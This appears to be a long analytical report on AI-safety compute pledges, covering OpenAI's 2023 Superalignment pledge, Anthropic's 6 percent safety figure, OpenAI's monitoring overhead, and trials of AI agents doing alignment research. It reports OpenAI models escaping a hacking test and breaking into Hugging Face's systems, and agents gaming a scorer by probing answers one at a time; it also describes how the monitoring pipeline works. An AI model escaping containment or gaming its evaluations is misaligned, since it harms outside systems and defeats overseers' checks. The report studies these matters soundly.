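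The estimates use data from only four companies, and no correction can make up for that. Compute per employee and the cost of researchers relative to compute both rose for most of the decade, and anything else that rose over the same years could produce a similar slope. Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI systems did no research before 2025, so their estimates predate the AI agents that now let developers turn compute into research labour.

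### An older estimate from image recognition

Besiroglu and colleagues had already estimated σ in 2022, using published research instead of company purchases. They collected models from 2012 to 2021 for two standard tasks, classifying images and locating objects in them, and used 136 in their combined analysis. They compared each model's improvement over earlier ones with the compute that went into it and its team's ability. To measure ability, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict, from the authors' records, how often a paper would be cited and where it would appear.

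The estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, but the estimated returns are low. In the combined data, doubling compute was associated with 11 to 13 percent faster progress, and doubling the team's human capital with 21 to 23 percent. At that rate, sixteen times the compute would make progress only 50 to 63 percent faster, compared with the fourfold increase in the earlier Cobb-Douglas example. That example assumed that doubling both inputs doubles output, whereas here doubling both would add less than 40 percent. A safety team could face equally weak returns even if compute and researchers were fairly good substitutes.

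The study is weak evidence about today's developers. Its compute figures cover only the published models, most of which are tiny by current standards, and not the failed experiments behind them. Besiroglu and colleagues also used an approximation of the CES formula that is accurate only when σ is near 1. Forethought quotes a later Epoch AI post whose writers knew of no good estimate for AI research and looked at estimates from other parts of the economy instead.

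### Must experiments grow with the models?

Choosing between Whitfill and Wu's two results requires knowing whether small experiments are informative about large models. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call this unclear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Small experiments may reveal little about what works at larger scales. Yet developers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and further research could improve those predictions.

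If predictions did improve, a fixed share of compute would allow more experiments. Suppose training compute quadruples in a year and researchers learn to get the same information from runs half as large relative to the newest model. The fixed share then provides four times as much compute, while each experiment needs only twice as much as before, so researchers can run twice as many.

Some evidence suggests that the scale of experiments matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Researchers who tested only small models would have missed much of the benefit. For example, according to Epoch AI, the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grows with training compute. However, Cunningham and colleagues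 suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. With less compute, they might have looked for and found other improvements.

### Better tests

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive. They blame the quality of the data and uncertainty about whether experiments must grow with training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also finds no public answer to how far compute limits research at the leading developers.

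The best test would be an experiment in which a company gives its research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compares their progress. Random assignment would prevent prices and purchases from influencing each other, but the experiment would be expensive, especially if the teams needed near-frontier runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human staff with AI systems to make it cheaper.

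*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a small test of whether better hardware improves an AI agent's research. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attempted eight research tasks three times each on powerful H100 chips, after earlier runs on weaker ones. Its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes the lack of consistent improvement to the agent's poor experimental design. The test varied only the chips, and a stronger agent might have made better use of them.

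The cheapest proposal is a survey in which managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. Under the CES formula, these estimates determine σ. If the product of the two separate gains is less than the joint gain, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. If the product equals the joint gain, σ is 1, and if it is greater, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. For example, suppose a manager expects 1.33 times the progress from doubling researchers alone, the same from doubling compute alone, and 2 times from doubling both. The separate gains multiply to 1.78, which is less than 2, so the inputs are complements.

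However, the answers barely differ. With equal weights, doubling compute alone multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, and few managers could tell these apart. A sixteenfold increase would make the difference clear, multiplying output by 1.88 or 6.25 respectively, but hardly any manager has seen compute grow that much without also hiring. A survey might still be useful for a pledge if it asked safety managers about the increase they expect to receive and which experiments they would run with it.

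### Which safety research fits which case

No estimate of σ for safety research appears to have been published by the end of 2026, nor any survey asking safety teams how more compute would affect their work. The closest evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers in general. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews, while one participant called human time "a very key constraint on progress". In an older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, respondents would more often spend additional funding on talent than on compute. Neither result measures how quickly the value of compute falls as a team receives more of it.

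Projects that change how the newest model is trained, such as the earlier example of training a model not to deceive its users, resemble the near-frontier case.

Testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour falls in between, because the team has to run the model but not train it. If developers divide extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more data, quadrupling training compute doubles the size of the model and roughly doubles the compute needed for each answer. The number of tests that a fixed share of the fleet can run would then double every year if the fleet quadruples every year. Whether the extra tests are useful depends on the method. An automated search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards can replace a good deal of human effort with compute, so σ may be high, but it is low if experts must read and judge every answer.

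A fixed share of compute creates a surplus fastest when researchers trace by hand how a small model works, because that work combines small experiments with a low σ. Neither of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates covers this combination.

Most safety teams probably do a mixture of these kinds of work. Suppose the 50 researchers in the running example start with 20,000 chips and use 10,000 for near-frontier training experiments, 5,000 for testing finished models and 5,000 for work on small models. Two years later, the company's fleet and its training compute have both grown sixteenfold. To do the same amount of each kind of work, the team now needs 160,000 chips for training experiments, 20,000 for tests and still 5,000 for small models. That adds up to 185,000 of the 320,000 chips that a 20 percent pledge provides, leaving 135,000 spare. If the company had doubled the team to 100 people who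 worked in the same way, they would need 370,000 chips, 50,000 more than the pledge provides.

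## Company records: what was pledged and what was spent

In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to safety work, but most of it never arrived, according to people who knew the team that expected it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much compute their safety work uses. These figures are hard to compare with each other or with the 2023 promise because each is a percentage of a different total.

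### The promise of July 2023

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. It aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

The words "secured to date" make this a fixed-stock pledge, so OpenAI owed safety researchers nothing from chips it secured later. OpenAI didn't explain whether "secured" covered only the chips it was already using or also those on order, which could have been a much larger number.

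Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new team. Most of Leike's previous team joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), which also quotes Leike's remark that 20 percent of compute "is not a small amount". The team had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, or roughly 3 percent of the 770 people the company had employed in late 2023. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, a fifth of the fleet would have given each member the equivalent of about 820 H100s, six times the company's average per employee. This figure is rough because the fleet was smaller in July than in December, any chips on order would have added to the total, and OpenAI expected other teams to use some of the compute.

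OpenAI planned to have AI do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, so that 25 people would not have to direct all these chips by hand. It would first build a system about as good as a human at this research, then scale up the work with "vast amounts of compute". To build that system, the team needed a training method in which AI systems help people judge work that people can't judge alone. It also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour in models and for its causes inside them. It would deliberately train some models to misbehave to check that its techniques caught them.

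Automated searches can use many chips with few staff, and the deliberately misaligned models might have had to be close in size to OpenAI's newest. The team therefore had uses for a lot of compute from the start. But it would have needed the most only after the automated researcher worked, and by then a fixed amount of compute set in 2023 would have been a small part of the company's total.

### Refused requests

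*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said that the team never received the compute. They said it had only its share of the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and that this share never came close to 20 percent. Researchers who needed chips for a new project between the quarterly meetings could ask for what OpenAI called "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Fortune.

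In 2026, The New Yorker put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. If that is a share of OpenAI's compute at the time, the team came slightly closer to the pledge than it seems, because the total was growing. If the total had doubled since July 2023, the team's share would have equalled 2 to 4 percent of the compute on which the pledge was based.

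In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that crucial research was getting harder to do. OpenAI then disbanded the team, little more than ten months after announcing it, and moved the remaining members to other parts of the company.

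Most of Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and people close to a team usually think it deserves more. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike made much the same complaint under his own name.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to reinstate him. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to secure its compute. Another source said that the shortage went back to the team's first days. The pledge depended on Sutskever's position in the company if the five are right, but it may never have affected how OpenAI divided its chips if the shortage was there from the start.

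### Whom the compute was for

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI's pledge had covered only compute "secured to date", so the senators were asking about a much larger promise than the one it had made. OpenAI answered that it had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" over several years. It said it had always meant this compute for safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was keeping the commitment. It did not say how much compute it had provided so far.

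The 2023 announcement supports part of this answer. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, including those that would apply the new methods. But the opening paragraph announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, so readers could easily conclude that the compute was for the team.

OpenAI's change to the pledge's purpose matters more than which team would get the chips. In 2023 it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence. It said this work would add to its separate work on the safety of existing models and on risks such as misuse and bias. A year later, it told the senators that the compute was for "AI safety", which covers both kinds of work. Under the broader description, chips already filtering ChatGPT's output could count towards the pledge, and OpenAI could have met much of it by relabelling compute it already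 used.

Kahn reports that after Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put more emphasis on rigorously testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Holmes notes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. That could well improve the research, since safety researchers would work alongside the people who build the models. But it also makes a compute pledge harder to check, because OpenAI no longer has a separate safety team whose chips anyone could count.

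### How a fixed stock shrinks

Even if OpenAI had delivered every promised chip at once, those chips would soon have been a small share of its compute. If the company's compute grows by a factor of g each year, 20 percent of the original stock is 20/gᵗ percent of the total after t years.

| Yearly growth in total compute | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
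| Doubles | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Triples | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Quadruples | 20% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Tripling is a convenient assumption, but OpenAI's compute has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, or slightly more than fourfold a year. That pace can hardly last, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Slower growth would slow the dilution of the safety share but not reverse it. If a company's compute tripled twice and then stopped growing, the share would stay at 2.2 percent.

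OpenAI never told the team how it would spread the compute over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said the promise could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI's July 2023 fleet could provide 100 units of compute a year, and the fleet tripled every year, the company would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 over four years. Giving the team 20 units every year would total 80, or 2 percent of the four-year supply, and giving it 5 units every year would total 20, or half a percent.

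Under the delayed schedule, the team would get 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years, leaving between 14 and 17 for the fourth. By then, the company could produce that much compute in about two days. A manager who turned down requests in the first year, when chips were scarce, could therefore have planned to make up the entire shortfall later with very little of the company's compute.

The reported 1 to 2 percent is consistent with the early years of that schedule. The four years run until July 2027, so under the loosest interpretation, OpenAI had not broken its promise when it dissolved the team. As of late 2026 it still had time to deliver the compute, although the team no longer existed to use it.

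One advantage of a fixed stock of chips over a fixed share is that it can't produce a surplus just because the company's fleet grows. A fixed stock may be adequate for safety researchers who study small models, though not for those who depend on near-frontier experiments.

### What the refusals reveal about returns

The team asked for more compute and had projects it could not carry out without more. This is some evidence that extra chips would have been useful at the team's existing level of compute, although some of the requests may have been of low value. It is very weak evidence about the value of extra chips at 20 percent, because the team never got near that level.

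The production function from earlier gives an estimate of what the full pledge would have added. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that a sensible balance is 400 chips per researcher, as in the running example, and that all the pledged compute was for the team's 25 members. Suppose also that they actually had 1 to 2 percent of the end-2023 fleet, or the equivalent of about 40 to 80 H100s each, compared with 820 under the full pledge. Delivering the full pledge would then have multiplied the team's output by between four and seven. The last chip delivered would have added about a seventh as much as one extra chip at the team's actual level of compute.

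If a sensible balance is only 40 chips per researcher, the team already had enough. The full pledge would then have raised its output by 40 to 90 percent, and the last chip would have added almost nothing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which balance is closer to the truth. The complaints about blocked projects and the plans to train misaligned models on purpose both suggest the higher one, but neither provides a number.

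The OpenAI case is much better evidence about enforcement than about marginal returns. OpenAI announced a percentage, then left the decisions to quarterly budget meetings, where the safety team competed with every other team. It had no agreed way of calculating the 20 percent and no schedule that would have shown by, say, January 2024 that it was behind. The pledge failed before diminishing returns could become a problem, so it doesn't show whether safety researchers can use a fifth of a company's compute.

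### Anthropic's 6 percent

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic introduced three measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to help the public follow AI development inside the leading companies: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

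Anthropic's 6 percent figure is a share of compute that excludes what it uses to serve customers, so it overstates safety's share of the company's total compute. Epoch AI's spending estimates for 2025 imply that R&D took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute. If that was still true in July 2026, safety work used about 3.6 percent of the total. If the share used to serve customers had grown by then, the figure would be lower.

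A figure for a single week could also easily be well above or below the year's average. Suppose safety work uses 6 of every 100 R&D chips, and a training run that uses 40 of the others ends. If the company then uses those 40 chips to serve customers, safety work has 6 of the remaining 60 R&D chips, so its share rises to 10 percent even though safety researchers have gained no chips. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI developers agree to slow down together.

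The estimate also depends on how a company classifies work that serves two purposes, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. If such work took another 5 percent of R&D compute, counting it as safety would almost double Anthropic's figure to 11 percent. In their proposed disclosures, Dean and Larsen treat compute as capabilities compute if the work has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also makes models safer. A company that used this rule might report a much lower safety share than one that counted everything its safety team did. Anthropic's safety category could also overlap with AI-driven R&D, which the company estimated used 12 percent of its R&D compute in the same week. An AI agent doing safety research could belong to both.

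Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic regards compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is plausible for the number of chips a company runs. Outsiders would find it much harder to verify that 6 percent of them were doing safety work, because safety work uses the same chips as other work and someone has to judge the purpose of each job.

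If Anthropic divides its chips sensibly by its own standards, 6 percent is the share at which one more chip is worth about as much to the company in safety research as in capabilities research. People outside the company may value safety research more highly than Anthropic does, so for them 6 percent could be too low.

Raising the share from 6 to 20 percent of R&D compute would give Anthropic's safety researchers 3.3 times as many chips. If they start with a sensible balance of compute and staff and the company hires no one else, their output would rise by 54 percent with σ at 0.5, 83 percent in the Cobb-Douglas case, and 100 percent with σ at 2. An additional chip would then add 21, 55 or 77 percent as much output, respectively, as it would have before the increase. A one-off increase would therefore produce a good deal of extra research even if compute and staff were complements.

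Reserving resources for safety work could become a policy question. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic gave it as an example of what compute tracking might make possible. This would amount to a pledge with a published starting point, which OpenAI's 2023 promise lacked.

### OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking skills escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent "of the inference compute being monitored". This figure resembles OpenAI's old pledge but is unrelated to it.

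The overhead of about 20% is a percentage of the monitored work only. If a model needs 100 chips for a monitored task, the monitors need about 20 more. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, likewise describes it as an addition to the compute used by whatever the system covers, and reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for it. Even if OpenAI monitored everything it did at this rate, the monitors would use about 20 of every 120 chips, or a sixth of the total.

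The system covers only reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as one called Sol use tools, for example to run code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The model produces output on each attempt just as it would for a customer, so inference makes up a large part of this training. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that a newer model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. The 20 percent figure is an average, because the compute needed for monitoring varies considerably between types of training and evaluation.

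For OpenAI as a whole, the overhead depends on how much of its compute goes into monitored work, which it has not stated.

### Why monitors need chips more than people

OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that examine the model's internal activity every time it produces a token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system pages the safety, security and research teams only if these investigators identify a likely breach of an important security boundary. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

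Most of the compute therefore goes into steps that involve no people. When a model's monitored output quadruples, so does the detectors' workload, and nobody has to design a new experiment to use the extra chips. The marginal product of compute declines little in this kind of safety work as long as the extra chips cover activity that would otherwise go unmonitored. Once all activity is covered, more chips could only make the checks more thorough.

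Human review still limits the last stage. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, four times the activity will page staff four times as often, and they have half an hour to judge each alert. OpenAI would then have to hire more people, build more accurate monitors, or let automated systems settle more of the alerts.

Monitoring could easily fill a large part of a compute pledge that doesn't exclude it. Take a company that pledges 20 percent of all its compute to safety and monitors its models at OpenAI's rate of overhead:

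| Monitored work, share of all compute | Monitoring, share of all compute | Left for safety research under the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 25% | 5% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 75% | 15% | 5% |

If the company expands its monitored work from 10 to 75 percent of its compute, it can cut safety research from 18 to 5 percent without breaking its 20 percent pledge. The cut might happen without anyone deciding on it, because monitoring grows with use and the research teams get whatever is left.

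The company's managers could reasonably reply that both monitoring and research should count as safety, since monitors prevent break-ins today and research might prevent them some years from now. A pledge that covers monitoring is also less likely to leave chips idle than one that covers only research by a small team. But a company that sells powerful AI agents needs monitors anyway to protect its customers and itself, so counting them toward the pledge comes close to relabelling compute it would have used regardless. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a break-in, not because of a compute pledge.

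The simplest remedy is to report monitoring separately. Dean and Larsen do this in a hypothetical company disclosure, in which safeguards that check for misuse take 4 percent of all compute and research without significant effects on capabilities takes another 4 percent. If the company reported only a single safety figure of 8 percent, outsiders could not tell how much of it went to research.

After the break-in, OpenAI also delayed work for safety reasons, which no compute share measures. The company put its largest planned training run on hold and kept many other jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Extra chips would not have helped a safety researcher whose experiment was still waiting for a secure environment. The pause could also have raised safety's share of the compute in use, because less other work was running.

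### Compute per safety researcher

Judging whether 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute is a lot for its safety researchers requires knowing how many there are. None of the three measurements Anthropic introduced covers staff numbers, and the company's total of about 5,300 employees sets only a very loose upper limit.

The table shows what different assumed team sizes would imply. Josh You's estimate, cited earlier, puts Anthropic's third-quarter bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion, which is about $40 billion at an annual rate. If R&D took 40 to 60 percent of that, the safety share comes to between $1.0 billion and $1.4 billion a year.

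| Assumed number of safety researchers | Share of all employees | Compute per researcher per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | $10 million to $14 million |
| 300 | 6% | $3 million to $5 million |
| 1,000 | 19% | about $1 million to $1.4 million |

The number of researchers changes the result tenfold, while the assumed range for R&D spending changes it by only half. The estimate treats the week in July as typical of the quarter and all infrastructure spending as compute, which probably makes the amounts somewhat too high.

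The count of about 25 people on OpenAI's Superalignment team is firmer, but it covers only one team in May 2024. It excludes everyone who worked on the safety of existing products, and Kahn mentions at least six other safety researchers, from various teams, who had left the company in the preceding months. OpenAI's total was higher than 25 even then, so dividing its current computing fleet by that number would give an enormous, meaningless figure for compute per safety researcher.

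Safety staff and compute have become harder to count since OpenAI moved the team's members into its general research organisation. A person who spends two days a week testing whether a new model deceives its users, and three days making it better at programming, could count as one safety researcher, two fifths of one, or none. The chips that person uses could be counted in the same three ways. If a company counts all of the chips as safety compute but only two fifths of the person as safety staff, its compute per safety researcher looks two and a half times as high as it is.

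The trend in safety's share of compute may be easier to establish than its level, because a company that keeps its definitions the same can compare one year with the next. If Anthropic had 300 safety researchers, kept their share of R&D compute at 6 percent and quadrupled that compute within a year, it would need 900 more safety researchers to keep compute per researcher constant.

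## Trials and assessments of AI systems as safety researchers

A company that can't hire 900 safety researchers in a year may be able to run AI systems that do some of their work. It could then use pledged compute for AI research labour as well as experiments. If that labour is good enough, the value of compute stops falling and rises again. In 2026 Anthropic tested its models as researchers on alignment problems, and an outside evaluator estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research in general.

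### When compute supplies labour

In the earlier examples, L counted only people. If AI systems can also do research, it becomes

L = H + bK′

H is the human staff, K′ is the compute used to run AI researchers, and b is the research labour that one unit of K′ yields. The rest of the compute, K, still goes to experiments. In the running example, a unit of staff is 50 people and a unit of compute is 20,000 chips, so b = 1 means that 400 chips do the work of one researcher.

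In the third year of that example, with 16 units of compute, H = 1 and σ = 0.5, one more unit of staff is worth 256 more units of compute. Moving a few chips from experiments to AI researchers is therefore worthwhile once b exceeds 1/256. An AI system that needs about 100,000 chips to match one person would meet that threshold. If chips replace people more easily in experiments, the AI has to be better, and b must exceed 1/16 at σ = 1 and 1/4 at σ = 2.

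The team gets the most research when its last chip would add as much running AI researchers as running experiments. That requires (F/K)² = b(F/L)², or L/K = √b. With b = 0.1, the team should spend 9.75 of its 16 units on AI researchers, which almost doubles its labour and leaves 6.25 units for experiments. The table first shows the fall in marginal product from the earlier example, then holds compute at 16 units while b rises.

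| Compute | b | Share of compute running AI researchers | Output | Marginal product of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | too low to use | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | too low to use | 0% | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 16 | below 1/256 | 0% | 1.88 | 0.007 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 34% | 1.92 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 61% | 3.0 | 0.115 |
| 16 | 1 | 47% | 8.5 | 0.5 |

While human labour is the bottleneck, the marginal product of compute falls to about a seventieth of its starting value. It returns to 0.5 once 400 chips can do one person's work. As b increases, the share of compute used to run AI researchers rises and then falls, because at high b a few chips supply plenty of labour.

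With the best split, the marginal product of compute is 2b/(1 + √b)², which doesn't depend on how much compute the team has. The team can divide each new batch of chips between experiments and AI researchers in the same proportion, so the marginal product stays constant as long as b does and recovers only if b rises.

AI researchers help much less when experiments must grow with the company's largest models and the team therefore can't run more experiments in the third year than in the first. Even with b = 1, the best split raises output by only 36 percent, and the marginal product of compute rises from 0.03 to 0.08.

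### Trials on problems with a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the trial, a very small model judged, often wrongly, which of two chatbot replies was better, and a larger model had to learn from those judgments. A method scored 0 if the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

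Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000 including the compute for training. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later trial, two people working seven eight-hour days would have cost $16,800. The agents therefore scored much higher for a similar cost.

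The agents' methods did not always work in other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted it badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the data and models used to find them.

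The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some found the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, although the point was to learn from the weak model's judgments.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, guarded more carefully against cheating. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method in writing, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and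 sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The evaluator measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method closed on several tests, and rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test or revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

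The agents' methods also reduced the misbehaviour on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is the best evidence so far that AI systems can do useful safety work on a large model, though the audit covered only the same ten kinds of misbehaviour.

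### Why low running costs are not enough

Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run each agent. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that would pay for two chips, whereas each researcher in the running example has 400. An agent that did as much per hour as a person would make b about 200. If it did only a thousandth as much, b would be 0.2, and the marginal product of compute would still recover to 0.19. The cost of running the agents is therefore hardly an obstacle on problems like these.

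But extra agents may not add much labour if they all have the same ideas. Wen and colleagues found that their agents soon converged on a few approaches unless each agent started from a different research direction, and that assigning directions gave much better results. Chen and colleagues, using a newer model, found no such benefit. Agents that started from human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own, even though 98 percent of the agents' methods for stopping models from agreeing with false beliefs used the same basic technique.

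Neither trial tested whether agents can do research without a score to aim at. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested this for AI research in general by asking agents to produce work fit for a leading conference, with almost unlimited compute for running them. The paper reports that the agents handled the engineering well, fixing faulty code and running demanding experiments without help. Experts found their initial hypotheses interesting, but when experiments refuted those hypotheses, the agents struggled to come up with a new approach. They also used their resources poorly and lost track of the deadline. Having more compute to run on did not make up for the agents' lack of judgment.

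### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The trials measure agents on chosen problems, while the broadest evidence about AI labour inside a developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it did not measure progress in safety.

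Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

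Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but, in METR's words, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have helped show whether chips or people were holding research back, which anyone designing a compute pledge needs to know.

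Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates from the published findings that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the labour. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to speed up two- to threefold. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, labour must then rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain.

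The result depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.5 and a sensible initial balance of staff and chips, extra labour alone could at most double research output, and any larger increase would also require more compute for experiments. Tadepalli, using a function close to Cotra's, argues that Anthropic probably did add compute, since faster researchers can make use of more experiments. Accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half.

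Estimates of the gain in labour based on computer code are more cautious. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies output per researcher more than doubled, although others at METR disagree. Anthropic cautions in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

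Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven R&D used 12 percent of its R&D compute in a week of July allows a rough calculation of b. If AI increased labour fourfold, the lowest of Cotra's figures, it supplied three times as much labour as the human staff. At a company with 16 units of compute for each unit of staff, b would then be about 1.6, more than enough to bring the marginal product of compute back to its starting level. b would be higher with less compute per person. The calculation combines a July estimate with an October one and assumes that the 12 percent includes all AI labour. It also concerns all of a company's research, a large part of which is writing code.

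### Cheaper labour and wider ability

The formula L = H + bK′ treats AI labour and human labour as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows when this assumption fails by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, so it corresponds to b. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If efficiency were all that mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible.

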